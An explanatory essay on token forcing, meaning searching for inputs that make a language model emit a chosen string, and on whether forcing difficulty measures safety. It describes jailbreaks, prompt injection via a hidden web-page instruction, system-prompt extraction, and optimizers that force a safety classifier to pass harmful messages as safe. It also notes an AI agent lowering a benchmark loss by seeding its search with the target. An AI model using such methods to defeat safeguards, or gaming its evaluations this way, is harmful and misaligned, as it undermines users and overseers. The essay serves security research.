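# Forcing arbitrary outputs as a measure of how controllable a language model is

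## What it means to force an output, and what the measure is supposed to show

A language model reads text and continues it, working in units called tokens, each a word or part of a word. In token forcing, someone first chooses a continuation, called the target, and then searches for an input that makes the model produce exactly those tokens. The target can be any sequence. For example, in *Coercing LLMs to Do and Reveal (Almost) Anything*, Geiping, Shu and colleagues (2024) made a chat model reply with a string of random numbers.

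Researchers force a model to produce useless outputs, such as random numbers, to measure how hard it is to find an input that produces them. If the search takes a minute of computation for one model and a week for another, the difference seems to show how far outsiders can control each model, and perhaps how risky each is to deploy. But inferring that a model is safer because the search takes longer requires several further steps, each of which can fail.

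### From input to output

A language model is a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that this token comes next. After "The capital of France is", the token for "Paris" might get 0.9, while tens of thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.1. To generate text, separate software repeatedly picks one token, adds it to the end of the sequence and runs the model again on the longer sequence.

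The software can pick each token at random, in proportion to the probabilities, so the same input can give different replies. Under greedy decoding, it always picks the most probable token. *What's the Magic Word?* (Bhargava, Looi and colleagues, 2023) treats greedy decoding as random sampling with the "temperature", which controls how much chance enters, set to zero. The paper uses greedy decoding because it makes the system deterministic. This is convenient for token forcing because a given input either always produces the target or never does.

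Before the model sees a user's message, a chatbot application wraps it in a chat template, a fixed format whose markers show where the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt) end, where the user's turn starts and where the reply should begin. The model still receives all of this as a single sequence of tokens. In its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, the US standards institute NIST (2025) attributes many security weaknesses of language-model applications to the lack of separate channels for data and instructions. It compares the flaw to SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a web form. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell studied whether models can distinguish their own privileged text from untrusted user text and, according to Willison's (2026) summary, found that they cannot.

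Developers also train the model after pretraining, the first phase, in which it learns to predict internet text. They fine-tune it on answers that people wrote. Then they have people compare outputs, train a second model to predict which ones people prefer, and reward the language model for outputs that the second model scores highly. Safety training uses steps like these to teach refusals. It makes the tokens that open a refusal very likely after a harmful request. A continuation that complies becomes unlikely, but its probability does not drop to zero, and some other input may raise it again.

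### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and extraction

A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to help with something its safety training taught it to refuse. For example, if a chatbot declines to write a rude limerick about the user's brother and the user rewords the request until it complies, the successful rewording is a trivial jailbreak.

In a prompt injection, the attacker is someone other than the user. For example, a user asks an assistant to turn a recipe page into a shopping list. The page contains a hidden sentence with instructions for any AI that reads it to recommend a certain brand of flour, and the assistant includes an advertisement in the list. Willison (2024) complained that people keep using "prompt injection" when they mean jailbreaking. NIST's official vocabulary does not help much, because it uses "direct" prompt injection for users who override the system prompt themselves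 and "indirect" for cases like the recipe page.

Extraction means getting a model to reveal text held in its weights or in its hidden context. For example, a customer might get a bakery's chatbot to recite instructions that were meant to stay private. Geiping and colleagues used an input made entirely of non-alphabetic characters to get Llama-2-7b-chat (2023) to repeat its system prompt word for word, even though the prompt prohibited this.

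These attacks differ in how closely they resemble token forcing. Someone injecting text into a web page may want one exact output, such as a particular link or command, in which case the attack is token forcing under awkward conditions. Someone attempting extraction cannot specify the target output because they don't know it. Jailbreaks fall in between. The attacker doesn't have the harmful answer either, so automated jailbreaks usually force only a short agreeable opening and rely on the model to continue from there.

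### The token-forcing loss

The probability of a whole target is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed from the input and the target tokens that come before. Long products of small numbers are awkward to work with, so researchers take the logarithm and flip the sign:

L(x) = −Σ log p(t_i | x, t_1 … t_(i−1))

Here t_i is the i-th token of the target, the sum runs over the whole target, and x is everything the model reads before it replies. *Claudini* (Panfilov, Romov and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss to compare search algorithms, and its x includes the system prompt, the template, the user's question and the searched-for tokens. The optimizer, which is the search algorithm, tries to lower L by changing only the searched-for tokens. A loss of zero means the model is certain to produce the target.

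Each term in the sum assumes that the model has already produced the earlier target tokens, even if it would really have written something else. Researchers call this teacher forcing, and they train models the same way. *Soft Teacher Forcing* (2026) contrasts it with generation, where the model continues from its own previous output. Token forcing minimises the same kind of expression as training, but adjusts the input instead of the weights.

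If the model gives the three tokens of a target probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, the product is 0.36. The loss is 0.69 + 0.22 + 0.11 = 1.02, an average of 0.34 per token, and e^(−1.02) equals the same 0.36.

Panfilov and colleagues used targets of ten tokens drawn at random from the vocabulary. The best optimizer that Anthropic's model Claude designed for them reached an average loss of 0.26 per token on Qwen-2.5-7B, a small open-weight model from 2024, for targets that weren't used to design it. Over ten tokens the total loss is 2.6, which gives the whole target a probability of e^(−2.6), or about 7%. GCG, a standard optimizer from 2023, averaged a loss of 4.4 per token across five small open models, which gives the whole target a probability of e^(−44), or around one in 10^19. The gap between 0.26 and 4.4 looks small on a chart, but it separates an output that appears about once in fourteen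 tries from one that practically never appears.

These conversions treat the loss as an average per token. Panfilov and colleagues write it as a sum, but their figures make sense only as an average. Guessing blindly among the 32,000 tokens of Llama-2's vocabulary gives a loss of ln 32,000, or 10.4, per token, and the weakest optimizers in their comparison have losses between 13 and 15 on Llama-2-7B, which is too low for a sum over an entire target. The 7% also shouldn't be read as a success rate, because the losses behind the 0.26 have a standard deviation of 0.4, so some targets were probably near certain and others very unlikely.

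The total loss also doesn't determine whether greedy decoding will produce the target. If a total loss of 2.6 is spread evenly over ten tokens, each has a probability of 0.77, so each is the most probable choice at its step and the model outputs the full target. If one token accounts for all of the loss and the other nine are certain, that token has a probability of 0.07. Greedy decoding will most likely choose a different token there, and the output will diverge from the target from that point on. Success is guaranteed only when the total loss is below ln 2, about 0.69, because every token then has a probability above one half.

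### Controllable by whom

In token forcing, controllability means how fully whoever supplies the input can determine the output, whether or not the developer wants this. The term comes from control theory, the branch of engineering that studies which states a system can reach through changes to its inputs. Bhargava and colleagues call a model controllable if, for every starting text and every possible sequence of tokens, some added input makes the model produce that sequence. In *Taming AI Bots*, Soatto and colleagues (2023) require this only for meaningful sentences, but each must be reachable with near certainty. Their definition excludes strings of random tokens, which Bhargava and colleagues include.

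Operators use "control" differently, to mean that a model does what they ask, such as writing more formally or keeping a reply short. *GenCtrl* (Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues, 2026) studies this by sampling many prompts and recording which values of an attribute, such as formality or length, the replies take. It found that control is fragile and that models are seldom fully controllable even on simple tasks. The same models could still be easy to force, because forcing needs only one input that works, however bizarre, and an optimizer can try a huge number of them. Steering needs sensible prompts to work from whatever point the conversation has reached. An operator would want a model to be easier to steer, while a security team would want it to be harder to force.

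Control can also mean people's ability to oversee, correct or stop AI systems, which some worry could be lost. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) has a section on assessing this risk. Token forcing has little bearing on it. A model whose outputs any stranger can force is not under human control in this sense, and resistance to forcing doesn't ensure that people could stop a model.

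### Three claims in one

The worry is about attacks, but these are hard to score, which is the main reason to measure forcing instead. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that "harmful" output has no formal definition. Early jailbreak studies searched replies for telltale phrases, and later ones use another language model as a judge, which introduces that model's mistakes. An exact target needs no judge, because the model either printed it or did not. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue for simple proxy tasks of this kind, such as forcing a specific benign output. Panfilov and colleagues see a further advantage in random targets, which have no meaning or pattern for the optimizer to exploit, so a low loss should reflect good searching.

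Research on image classifiers had a comparable toy problem, robustness to tiny changes in the pixels, which Rando and colleagues describe as a necessary but not sufficient condition for real robustness. Resistance to forcing may not even be necessary, since repeating any harmless string on request is not a failure. Rando and colleagues also say that asking a model to repeat harmful text reveals no meaningful new vulnerability.

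So the slogan "forcing difficulty tracks risk" needs unpacking. It can mean any of these:

1. Optimizers that force arbitrary strings well also succeed at real attacks.
2. Models whose outputs are harder to force are safer in use.
3. A change that makes forcing harder also lowers real risk.

The claim about optimizers has the most direct support. Researchers can test it by keeping the model fixed and varying the algorithm. Panfilov and colleagues took optimizers that AI agents had developed on three small models with random targets, and ran them against Meta-SecAlign-70B (2025), a model trained to resist prompt injection. The optimizer behind the 0.26 above succeeded on all 50 test instructions, compared with 82% for the best earlier method after tuning. This is good evidence of transfer across models but weaker evidence of transfer across tasks, because success in the injection test meant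 making the model print one fixed word, which is still token forcing, only with a much shorter target.

A buyer can't use these results to tell which of two models is safer. Even when it is clear which optimizer is better, the ranking of models can change with the optimizer. With GCG, Qwen-2.5-7B looks far harder to force than Llama-2-7B (2023), with an average loss of 7.6 against 4.2. With the newer optimizer, Qwen-2.5-7B looks easier to force, with an average loss below 0.3 against 4.5 for Llama-2-7B.

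Testing whether harder-to-force models are safer requires many models, one forcing procedure and a separate measure of how well the models resist attacks. *Fast Proxies for LLM Robustness Evaluation* (Beyer, Schuchardt and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar study that used other quick tests instead of random-token forcing. It covered 33 open models, most of them under 10 billion parameters, and examined whether the tests could predict which models would resist six kinds of attack. Across model families, the rank correlation reached 0.94 for the crudest test, which was to ask the model the harmful question unaltered and see whether it answered. A quick test can therefore rank small models well, at least against those six attacks, but the study doesn't show whether a forcing score can. To be worth using, a forcing score would have to predict resistance better than simply asking the question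 does. Safety in use also depends on what the model is connected to, which doesn't change the forcing loss. Geiping and colleagues note that a coerced chatbot merely returns text, while a coerced email assistant could send a user's whole inbox to a stranger.

Even if someone found that models that are harder to force suffer fewer successful attacks, that would not show that making a model harder to force makes it safer. A developer who takes security seriously probably adds many defenses at once, and forcing difficulty might rise without contributing to the drop in attacks. For example, a filter that rejects gibberish would block most inputs that optimizers find, so measured forcing difficulty would rise sharply, but the filter would not stop a jailbreak written in plain English.

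Earlier machine-learning research gives reasons to take this seriously. Schwinn and colleagues recall that adaptive attacks, which are built for a particular defence, broke more than 50 published defences. They also mention image classifiers that withstood small pixel changes but failed when somebody altered the colours. According to the International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), success rates for prompt injection have declined as training methods improved. That decline would support the claim about changes only if somebody had also measured forcing difficulty on the same models, before and after the same training, and found that it went up.

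## Which outputs some prompt can produce

If no input produces a given target output, an optimizer's failure to find one is no evidence of how well the model resists control. Interpreting a failed search therefore requires knowing which outputs some input can produce. Some theorems imply that nearly every output can be produced, while others imply that nearly no long output can. These results are compatible because they assume different amounts of freedom in choosing the input.

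### The reachable set

Bhargava and colleagues start from a text x₀ that the prompt writer can't change and put a prompt of at most k tokens in front of it. An output y is reachable if at least one such prompt makes the model produce y immediately after x₀ under greedy decoding. The reachable set, Rᵏ(x₀), contains all reachable outputs. This definition rules out the trivial solution of typing y where the model's reply should go.

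Nobody can check full output controllability, which would require every one of infinitely many sequences to be reachable, so Bhargava and colleagues also define a statistical version, k-ε controllability. It needs a dataset of starting texts paired with targets. The model is k-ε controllable on this dataset if, for a randomly drawn pair,

Pr[ y ∉ Rᵏ(x₀) ] ≤ ε

If 97 of 100 pairs have a working prompt of ten tokens or fewer, the model is 10-0.03 controllable on those pairs. The same model can have a very different ε (here 0.03) on another dataset. Bhargava and colleagues tried only single-token targets.

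Finding a prompt that produces an output proves that the output is reachable, but a failed search may have missed such a prompt, so searches give only a lower bound on the reachable set. Cheng and colleagues consider reachable sets too hard to derive analytically, so they sample prompts and attach statistical guarantees to their estimates. These guarantees cover inputs that are typical of the chosen distribution, and a sample might almost never include the bizarre kind of prompt that an optimizer finds.

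To show that an output is out of reach, one needs a proof. Bhargava and colleagues give one for self-attention, the operation through which a language model combines information from different positions in a text. The model represents each token by a vector, a long list of numbers, called its embedding. At each position, self-attention transforms the vectors from the whole input and takes a weighted average of them. The result is the sum of a contribution from the fixed text and a contribution from the prompt. If the fixed text's contribution points partly in a wrong direction, the prompt has to cancel that part exactly, and each prompt token can only contribute so much. The desired output is unreachable if, at any position i of the fixed text,

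‖Yᵢ⊥‖ > k · γᵢ

Yᵢ⊥ is the part of the layer's output, computed from the fixed text alone, that lies at right angles to the desired vector. γᵢ limits how much of it one prompt token can correct:

γᵢ = eᵃ · σ · M / gᵢ

M is the length of the longest prompt embedding, and σ is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector before averaging. gᵢ is the total attention weight, before normalisation, on the fixed tokens. The exponent a grows with the size of the embeddings and of the matrices that compute the attention weights. The right-hand side of the inequality grows in proportion to k, so longer prompts leave fewer outputs unreachable.

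The theorem covers a single attention layer, which outputs a set of vectors rather than a token. Real models stack many layers with other operations in between, and Bhargava and colleagues list extending the theorem to whole blocks as an open problem. The bound may also be loose. Because a appears in an exponent, fairly ordinary weights could make k · γᵢ so large that the inequality rules out almost nothing.

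### The case that everything is reachable

*On Surjectivity of Neural Networks* (Jiang and Haghtalab, 2025) proves that the standard block of a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, is almost always surjective, meaning that every possible output of the block has at least one input that produces it. "Almost always" means that the exceptions take up zero volume in the space of possible weights, so a training run would practically never end on one.

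Their proof uses two features of the block. A residual connection adds the block's input to its output. Pre-layer normalization rescales the input to a standard size before the block does anything else with it. Each part of the block then has the form

g(x) = x + f(LN(x))

LN is the normalization and f is everything the part has learned to compute. Since LN(x) is bounded, so is f(LN(x)), and g therefore shifts its input by at most some fixed amount M. It is easy to see why g hits every value when x is a single number. A continuous function that stays within M of x runs from minus infinity to plus infinity, so it must pass through every value in between.

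In many dimensions, Jiang and Haghtalab use Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which states that any continuous map from a ball into itself sends at least one point to itself. An input x produces the target vector y if x = y − f(LN(x)). The right-hand side maps the ball of radius M + ‖y‖ + 1 into itself, so it has a fixed point, which is the required input. A stack of surjective blocks is also surjective.

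This argument does not depend on what the model has learned. Safety training changes f, and so changes which input leads to y, but some input always does. The result is consistent with that of Bhargava and colleagues, whose attention layer has neither the residual connection nor the normalization. Jiang and Haghtalab prove that attention alone is not almost always surjective.

They tried to find such inputs for GPT-2 (2019). Their 45 targets were 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 can't have seen in training, and 25 strings of up to 50 random words. They went through each target one position at a time, using 200 steps of gradient descent to adjust the input vector at that position so that the final layer decoded to the right token. This worked for all 45 targets and took about ten seconds per token on one A100 GPU.

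Chatbot users don't have that much freedom. Each target token had its own input vector, which didn't have to match the embedding of any real token. Researchers call an input made of freely chosen vectors a soft prompt. GPT-2 also never had to continue from its own previous output. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that their theorems assume direct control over the embeddings and do not directly apply to attacks that use discrete prompts and token-by-token generation.

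In generation, some pairs of output vectors are provably unreachable if the first vector becomes the input at the next position. The blocks can shift that input by at most a distance C, so the second output vector must lie within C of the first. Likewise, if a chat template ends with a fixed marker, the first output vector must lie within C of that marker's embedding, whatever the user writes before it.

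Unreachable vectors don't imply unreachable text, though. The model converts its final vector into a token by picking the highest-scoring one, and for every token in the vocabulary, there may well be a vector within distance C that gives it the highest score.

### Tokens that can never come first

A few tokens can't get the highest score, whatever the model's final vector is. A token's score is the dot product of that final vector and the token's output vector. The vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens, while the vectors typically have only hundreds or thousands of dimensions, so some tokens' output vectors can be weighted averages of other tokens' output vectors. Such a token's score is the same weighted average of the other tokens' scores, so it can't exceed the highest of them. Greedy decoding will never choose this token, even with a soft prompt.

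*Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) searched 150 public language and translation models for tokens that can never be the most probable next token. It found some in 13 models, and very few in each. These tokens hardly matter in ordinary use, but anyone who draws random targets from a whole vocabulary should check for them, because no prompt can make greedy decoding produce a target that contains one.

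When the software picks tokens at random, any token can appear, because the model gives every token a probability above zero. Every finite string then has some chance of following every prompt, so useful definitions of reachability assume greedy decoding or require a minimum probability.

### Amplifying a rare behaviour

A prompt can also raise a small probability step by step. Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, prove this for kinds of behaviour, such as rudeness, and not for exact strings. They assume a function that scores every sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good), and measure a model's behaviour by the average score of the sentences it produces. Then they write the model as a mixture of a badly behaved and a well-behaved component:

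P = α · P₋ + (1 − α) · P₊

After safety training, the weight α of the bad component might be one in a hundred million. Now somebody fills the prompt with sentences that are typical of P₋. Each of these sentences is more probable under P₋ than under P₊, so each shifts the model's continuation towards P₋. If every sentence multiplies the odds by e^β, the bad component catches up with the good one after ln(1/α)/β sentences. The theorem guarantees a prompt that brings the average score down to the level of the bad component, give or take a tolerance τ, with a length of

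(ln(1/α) + ln(1/τ) + ln 4) / β

sentences. Because of the logarithm, making the behaviour a thousand times rarer adds only 6.9 to the numerator. From experiments with Llama models, Wolf and colleagues estimate that ln(1/α) lies between 18 and 30 and β between 5 and 20. With a tolerance of 0.1, the formula then gives between one and seven sentences.

Anyone can split a probability distribution into two parts, so the argument depends on what the theorem assumes about them. First, the next sentence must separate P₋ from P₊ by at least β on average, however much bad text came before. Second, the average score of P₋, the bad component, must stay below some negative number after every possible prompt. This second condition fails if any prompt can make P₋ produce good text on average.

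Wolf and colleagues can't extract such components from a real model, so they trained a copy of Llama 2 13B chat (2023) to be disagreeable as a stand-in for P₋ and fed its sentences to the original. The original began behaving badly after roughly three sentences, in line with their estimate, and an extra prompt asking for good behaviour delayed this by about one sentence. They also found that β was five times larger for the chat model than for its pretrained version. Based on two behaviours in this one model, they conjecture that training on human preferences makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to single out, which would partly undo the benefit of the training.

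The theorem is of little use for exact strings, because its prompts consist of samples of the behaviour itself. If the behaviour were "printing this random string", the prompt would contain the string and the model would only have to copy it.

### Counting prompts

The opposing case needs no knowledge of what happens inside a model. Under greedy decoding every prompt has exactly one output. A vocabulary of |V| tokens allows |V|ᵏ prompts of k tokens and |V|ⁿ outputs of n tokens, so prompts of this length reach at most a fraction

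|V|ᵏ / |V|ⁿ = |V|^(k−n)

of the outputs. With a vocabulary of 32,000, prompts of ten tokens and outputs of twelve, this is 32,000⁻², or about one in a billion. Training can't change it, and neither can a larger model. A system prompt or chat template around the searched-for tokens makes no difference either, because adding the same text to every prompt doesn't create more prompts. An experimenter who gives the optimizer fewer tokens than a random target contains should therefore expect failure, and it would be a mistake to credit the model with it.

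When prompts and outputs have the same length, the bound allows every output to be reachable, but only if no two prompts produce the same output. If each prompt were assigned an output at random, about 37% of the outputs would be unreachable. Real models presumably leave more outputs unreachable, since many different gibberish prompts are likely to produce similar replies.

Relaxing the requirement that a prompt produce its output with certainty doesn't help much. The probabilities of all outputs after a given prompt add up to one, so at most e^L of them can have a total loss of L or less. If a total loss of 2.6 counts as success, as with Claude's best optimizer on Qwen-2.5-7B (2024), each prompt succeeds for at most 13 outputs, and the fraction in the example rises from one in a billion to 13 in a billion.

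Yu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt*, use this kind of counting to prove theorems about hard prompts, which consist of real tokens. For any transformer, question and loss threshold, there are sufficiently long answers whose loss no prompt can bring below the threshold if the prompt is at least one percent shorter than the answer.

They also prove that a short prompt's influence fades as the reply grows, because attention spreads over all the text so far and the prompt's share of it shrinks. If the reply is much longer than the prompt, adding the prompt hardly changes the average loss per token, though the prompt can still determine the first few words.

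Very long prompts have the opposite effect and overwhelm the question's influence, so two questions of the same length with the same last token get nearly the same answer. Yu and colleagues regard this as a defect because they want a single prompt to help with many different questions. But it is an advantage for somebody trying to force an output, because the surrounding text loses its influence. The inequality for self-attention is consistent with this, since it lets a longer prompt cancel more of what the fixed text contributes.

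The experiments by Yu and colleagues are less informative about forcing. They gave 90 problems from the AIME, an American mathematics competition, to four open models. A generic instruction to reason step by step did not change how many problems any of the models solved on the first attempt. When the prompt included a condensed solution about a tenth as long as the full answer, GPT-OSS-120B (2025) solved 84 problems, up from 59. When the prompt contained the condensed solutions to all 90 problems at once, it solved 77. This fits the theory, but it isn't surprising that models do better when the prompt contains most of the solution. A correct answer can also be worded in many ways, so solving a problem doesn't require producing one exact string, as forcing does.

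### Soft prompts have limits too

Simple counting doesn't work for soft prompts, because there are infinitely many vectors to choose from. Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, get around this by noting that computers store numbers with limited precision, so a model can't distinguish between vectors that are too close together. If the vectors have d dimensions and a maximum size r, and the precision is h, then m of them can lead to at most

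(1 + 2r/h)^(d·m)

different outputs. Comparing this with the |V|ⁿ possible sequences of n tokens gives a threshold:

n = m · d · ln(1 + 2r/h) / ln |V|

Beyond a threshold output length, a soft prompt with a fixed number of vectors cannot produce every sequence, and each further token shrinks the reachable share by a factor of |V|, the vocabulary size. The threshold is proportional to the number of vectors. With 1,000 dimensions, 1,000 distinguishable values in each and a vocabulary of 32,000, each soft vector could raise it by up to about 670 tokens, whereas a real prompt token can raise it by only one. A successful soft-prompt attack is therefore weak evidence that a user could type a prompt with the same effect.

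*Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues, 2025) had used a similar argument to prove that the number of question-answer pairs a prompt can make a transformer memorise grows at most in proportion to the prompt's length.

To test the threshold, Meyer and colleagues froze a model and optimized between one and five soft vectors to lower its loss on a target. Then they let the model generate greedily and checked whether the output matched the target exactly. They tried twenty targets for each combination of prompt and target lengths, using either passages from books or strings of random tokens. The models had at most 3 billion parameters and came from the Pythia (2023), Qwen-2.5 (2024), Llama-3.2 (2024) and Gemma-3 (2025) families.

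On Qwen-2.5-1.5B, nearly all attempts succeeded up to a critical length, beyond which the success rate fell steeply. The length at which half of the attempts succeeded grew almost exactly in proportion to the number of vectors. A given number of vectors could produce longer book passages than random strings. Meyer and colleagues think this is because natural text has structure that the model can use, so the vectors have less to store.

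The predicted thresholds were too high, as expected of an upper bound. For book passages, the simplest version of the formula overshot the measured slope by a factor of 8 to 20 across seven models. A refined version, which accounts for the fact that embeddings fill only part of the available space and that some tokens are easier to produce than others, overshot by a factor of 5 to 11. The abstract puts the factor below 10, which slightly understates the top of that range. The optimizer may have missed soft prompts that would have worked, so the true limit lies somewhere between the measured and predicted ones.

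Meyer and colleagues also prove that a transformer can produce only finitely many sequences, even if prompts can be arbitrarily long. For this they have to assume that a model can't distinguish two prompts whose vectors are distributed in almost the same way. They concede that this assumption is not trivial and offer a weaker one that could replace it. If the original assumption holds, no transformer is fully output controllable in the sense of Bhargava and colleagues. But with the numbers from the example, most sequences would become unreachable only when their length is a number with about 3,000 digits. Some models abruptly fail to copy strings beyond a certain length, which Meyer and colleagues see as support for this limit. Those strings fit into an ordinary context window, however, so the failures probably have some other cause.

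### From existence to risk

Every model thus has reachable strings and, when prompt length is limited, unreachable ones too. The existence of unreachable strings doesn't show that a model is safe. In the example with ten and twelve tokens, the reachable fraction of one in a billion could still contain 10⁴⁵ strings, and we can't tell which ones by counting. Almost all strings of a given length are gibberish, so almost all unreachable strings are too. Harmful text is mostly ordinary language, which was easier to reach than random tokens in the soft prompt experiments. An attacker also rarely needs one exact wording. Jiang and Haghtalab point out that a model that isn't surjective may still produce every harmful output and miss only harmless ones.

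The ability to produce every output does not by itself make a model dangerous. The identity function is also surjective, meaning that it can produce every output, because it returns whatever it receives. Jiang and Haghtalab acknowledge that someone who forces a model to produce a text they already know learns nothing from it. They see more danger in robots, where an attacker may know exactly which movement would do damage and only needs the robot to carry it out.

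For chatbots, the more worrying case is the short agreeable opening that automated jailbreaks force. There are far more twenty-token prompts than five-token openings, so counting alone doesn't rule out forcing any given five-token opening with a twenty-token prompt. Showing that an opening is reachable doesn't show whether the model will continue helpfully after it.

Jiang and Haghtalab take their theorem as further evidence that safety training is not enough by itself, and contrast such training with filters that check a model's outputs. They may be right, but the theorem adds little support, because feeding arbitrary vectors into a model normally requires access to its weights, and anyone with the weights can also retrain the model to stop refusing. Users of a hosted chatbot can only send text. The theorem of Wolf and colleagues applies to text, so it is more relevant to these users, as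 long as its assumptions about the two components hold.

Whether some prompt can produce a given output also doesn't show which of two models is safer. Jiang and Haghtalab's theorem applies to practically all transformers with the standard block, well defended or not, and the counting bound applies to every model. Models can differ, however, in how hard it is to find a working input. Yu and colleagues prove that deciding whether a suitable prompt of limited length exists is NP-complete, even for a single question and answer under greedy decoding. Checking a proposed prompt is therefore easy, but nobody knows a fast method that finds one in all cases. Their proof encodes logic puzzles in specially constructed transformers, though, and trained models may be much easier to search. Jiang and Haghtalab also note that worst-case hardness doesn't protect a model, because an attacker only has to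 succeed on some harmful targets.

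## How to measure the cost of forcing an output

Researchers can measure how hard a model is to force by the length of the shortest prompt that works, the computation needed to find a working prompt, or the share of targets that the model reproduces exactly. They can also report the loss an optimizer reaches with a fixed amount of computation, which shows how close a failed search came to the target. These measures can rank two models differently.

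### The shortest prompt that works

Bhargava and colleagues measured how long a prompt had to be to force a single chosen token. They took starting texts of 8 to 32 tokens from Wikitext, a collection of Wikipedia articles, and searched for a prompt that made the model output the chosen token. They tried prompts of one, two, three, four, six, eight and ten tokens, in that order, and stopped at the first success. They built prompts of up to three tokens backwards, trying the entire vocabulary at each step, and used GCG for longer prompts.

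The first targets were the tokens that actually came next in the articles. With at most ten prompt tokens, the search succeeded in 97.2% of 5,000 cases on Falcon-7B (2023) and 98.6% on Llama-7B (2023), and in 97.0% of 500 cases on Falcon-40B (2023). When the targets were the model's 75 most probable next tokens, success rates were between 85% and 89%. The team also drew 616 targets uniformly from the whole vocabulary and tested them only on Falcon-7B, where the search succeeded for 46%.

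The search is therefore more likely to fail on an unlikely token. But among the uniformly drawn tokens that the search reached, the model's initial ranking barely predicted the prompt length needed. Some of the least likely tokens became the most likely with four prompt tokens or fewer. The initial loss on the target was also a poor predictor, although targets with a very low initial loss never needed long prompts. These comparisons exclude the 54% of targets that the search never reached. If low-ranked tokens are overrepresented among them, ranking matters more than the recorded prompt lengths suggest.

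Bhargava and colleagues also noticed that each additional prompt token cut the share of unreached targets by a roughly constant factor. They don't know whether this continues beyond ten tokens.

Prompt length is a sensible measure when space is scarce, for example when an attacker can only fill in a short form field, but it doesn't show how extensive the search was. At each length from four tokens up, GCG ran for 34 steps with 768 candidate prompts per step, or about 26,000 candidates. Geiping and colleagues ran it for 500 to 3,000 steps with 512 candidates per step, or up to 1.5 million. A longer search might have found shorter prompts or reached some of the missing 54%.

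### Loss at a fixed compute budget

*Claudini* gives every optimizer a 15-token suffix and 10¹⁷ arithmetic operations to force ten random tokens, and scores it by the lowest loss it reaches. Even a failed search yields a usable score, so a modest number of targets is enough to distinguish searches that nearly succeeded from those that came nowhere close.

How to set the budget for models of different sizes is less obvious. Running a model once takes roughly two operations per parameter per token, or 3.5 × 10¹¹ operations for a 7-billion-parameter model and 25 tokens of text, so the budget allows fewer than 300,000 candidates. A 70-billion-parameter model would get only a tenth as many, and might look harder to force merely because each attempt takes more computation. In its prompt injection tests, *Claudini* raises the budget from 10¹⁷ operations for an 8-billion-parameter model to 10¹⁸ for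 a 70-billion-parameter one, which roughly makes up for the difference. Equal operations are the relevant comparison for an attacker with a fixed amount of money to spend, but a test of whether the larger model resists forcing better should probably allow equal numbers of attempts.

Loss is only a stand-in for success, but the two can agree well. *Claudini* reports both for GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B (2025), an OpenAI model that classifies messages as safe or unsafe. The target was a fixed verdict that a harmful message is safe:

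| Average loss on new messages | Share of messages passed as safe |
|---|---|
| 1.23 | 30% |
| 1.02 | 40% |
| 0.91 | 48% |
| 0.37 | 75% |
| 0.23 | 80% |

Each row is a different optimizer, and the five have the same order in both columns. These results cover only one model and one target, though, and a low loss doesn't show how the optimizer reached it. GPT-5.5, one of the AI agents that designed optimizers for *Claudini*, reached a loss of 0.04 on random targets by starting the search from a prompt that already contained the target, since the ten-token target fit in the 15-token suffix.

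### Compute needed to succeed

A third option is to let the search run until it succeeds and report how many operations it took. This count comes closest to what people usually mean by cost, since it could be converted into dollars.

Averaging only over successful searches can make a model look easier to force than it is. Suppose an optimizer forces 90 of 100 targets on one model, in ten minutes on average, and only the ten easiest on another, in two minutes. The second model looks five times faster to force, although the optimizer failed on nine times as many targets. Reporting the median over all targets, with failures counted as longer than the search budget, avoids this as long as at least half of the searches succeed. On Falcon-7B, 54% of the searches for the uniformly drawn tokens failed, so we would know only that the median is larger than the budget.

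It's also unclear which computation to count. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a model trained to write prompts that make Llama-3.1 8B (2024) output a given string. Training this prompt writer takes a lot of compute, but each further string then takes very little. The average compute per string therefore depends on how many strings are forced, whereas a GCG search starts from scratch for each string.

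### The share of targets forced exactly

In *Talking Nonsense*, Cherepanova and Zou (2024) ran GCG for 1,000 steps on each of 800 target sentences from Wikipedia, news headlines, corporate emails and a collection of toxic texts. The prompts had 20 tokens. They counted an attempt as a success if the model's greedy output included the target sentence, whatever came after it.

This measure is easy to understand, but the percentages depend as much on the targets as on the model. For targets of up to ten tokens, the success rate was 71% on LLaMA-2-7B-chat (2023) and 91% on Vicuna-7B (2023). For targets of more than 22 tokens, it fell below 10% on LLaMA and below 20% on Vicuna. Lengthening the prompt from 20 to 30 tokens raised the LLaMA model's success rate on Wikipedia sentences from 40% to 67%. The success rate on strings of random tokens was below 3%.

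The success rate drops more for longer targets than it would if each ten-token stretch were independent. With a 71% chance for every ten tokens, the LLaMA model would produce a 22-token target 47% of the time. Cherepanova and Zou suggest that a prompt mainly influences the first few tokens of the output, because each later token depends on the ones just before it. Length may not explain the whole drop, since the long and short targets may have come from different sources, some harder than others.

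A success rate below 3% also shows a weakness of counting exact matches. If almost every attempt fails, two models can get nearly the same score even though one came much closer to the target each time. The loss is more informative in such cases.

The success rate and the average loss per token can rank models in opposite orders. Cherepanova and Zou report both, but label the loss "perplexity". (It must be the logarithm of perplexity, because many of the values are below one, and perplexity can't be.) On Wikipedia sentences, LLaMA-2-13B-chat had a lower loss than the 7B version, 0.53 against 0.60, which makes it look easier to force. But it reproduced only 30% of the sentences, against 40% for the 7B version. The larger model's failures may have been nearer to success, with a single wrong token spoiling an otherwise probable sentence. Or the averages may cover only the successful prompts,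 which the paper's wording leaves open.

### Exact match against partial overlap

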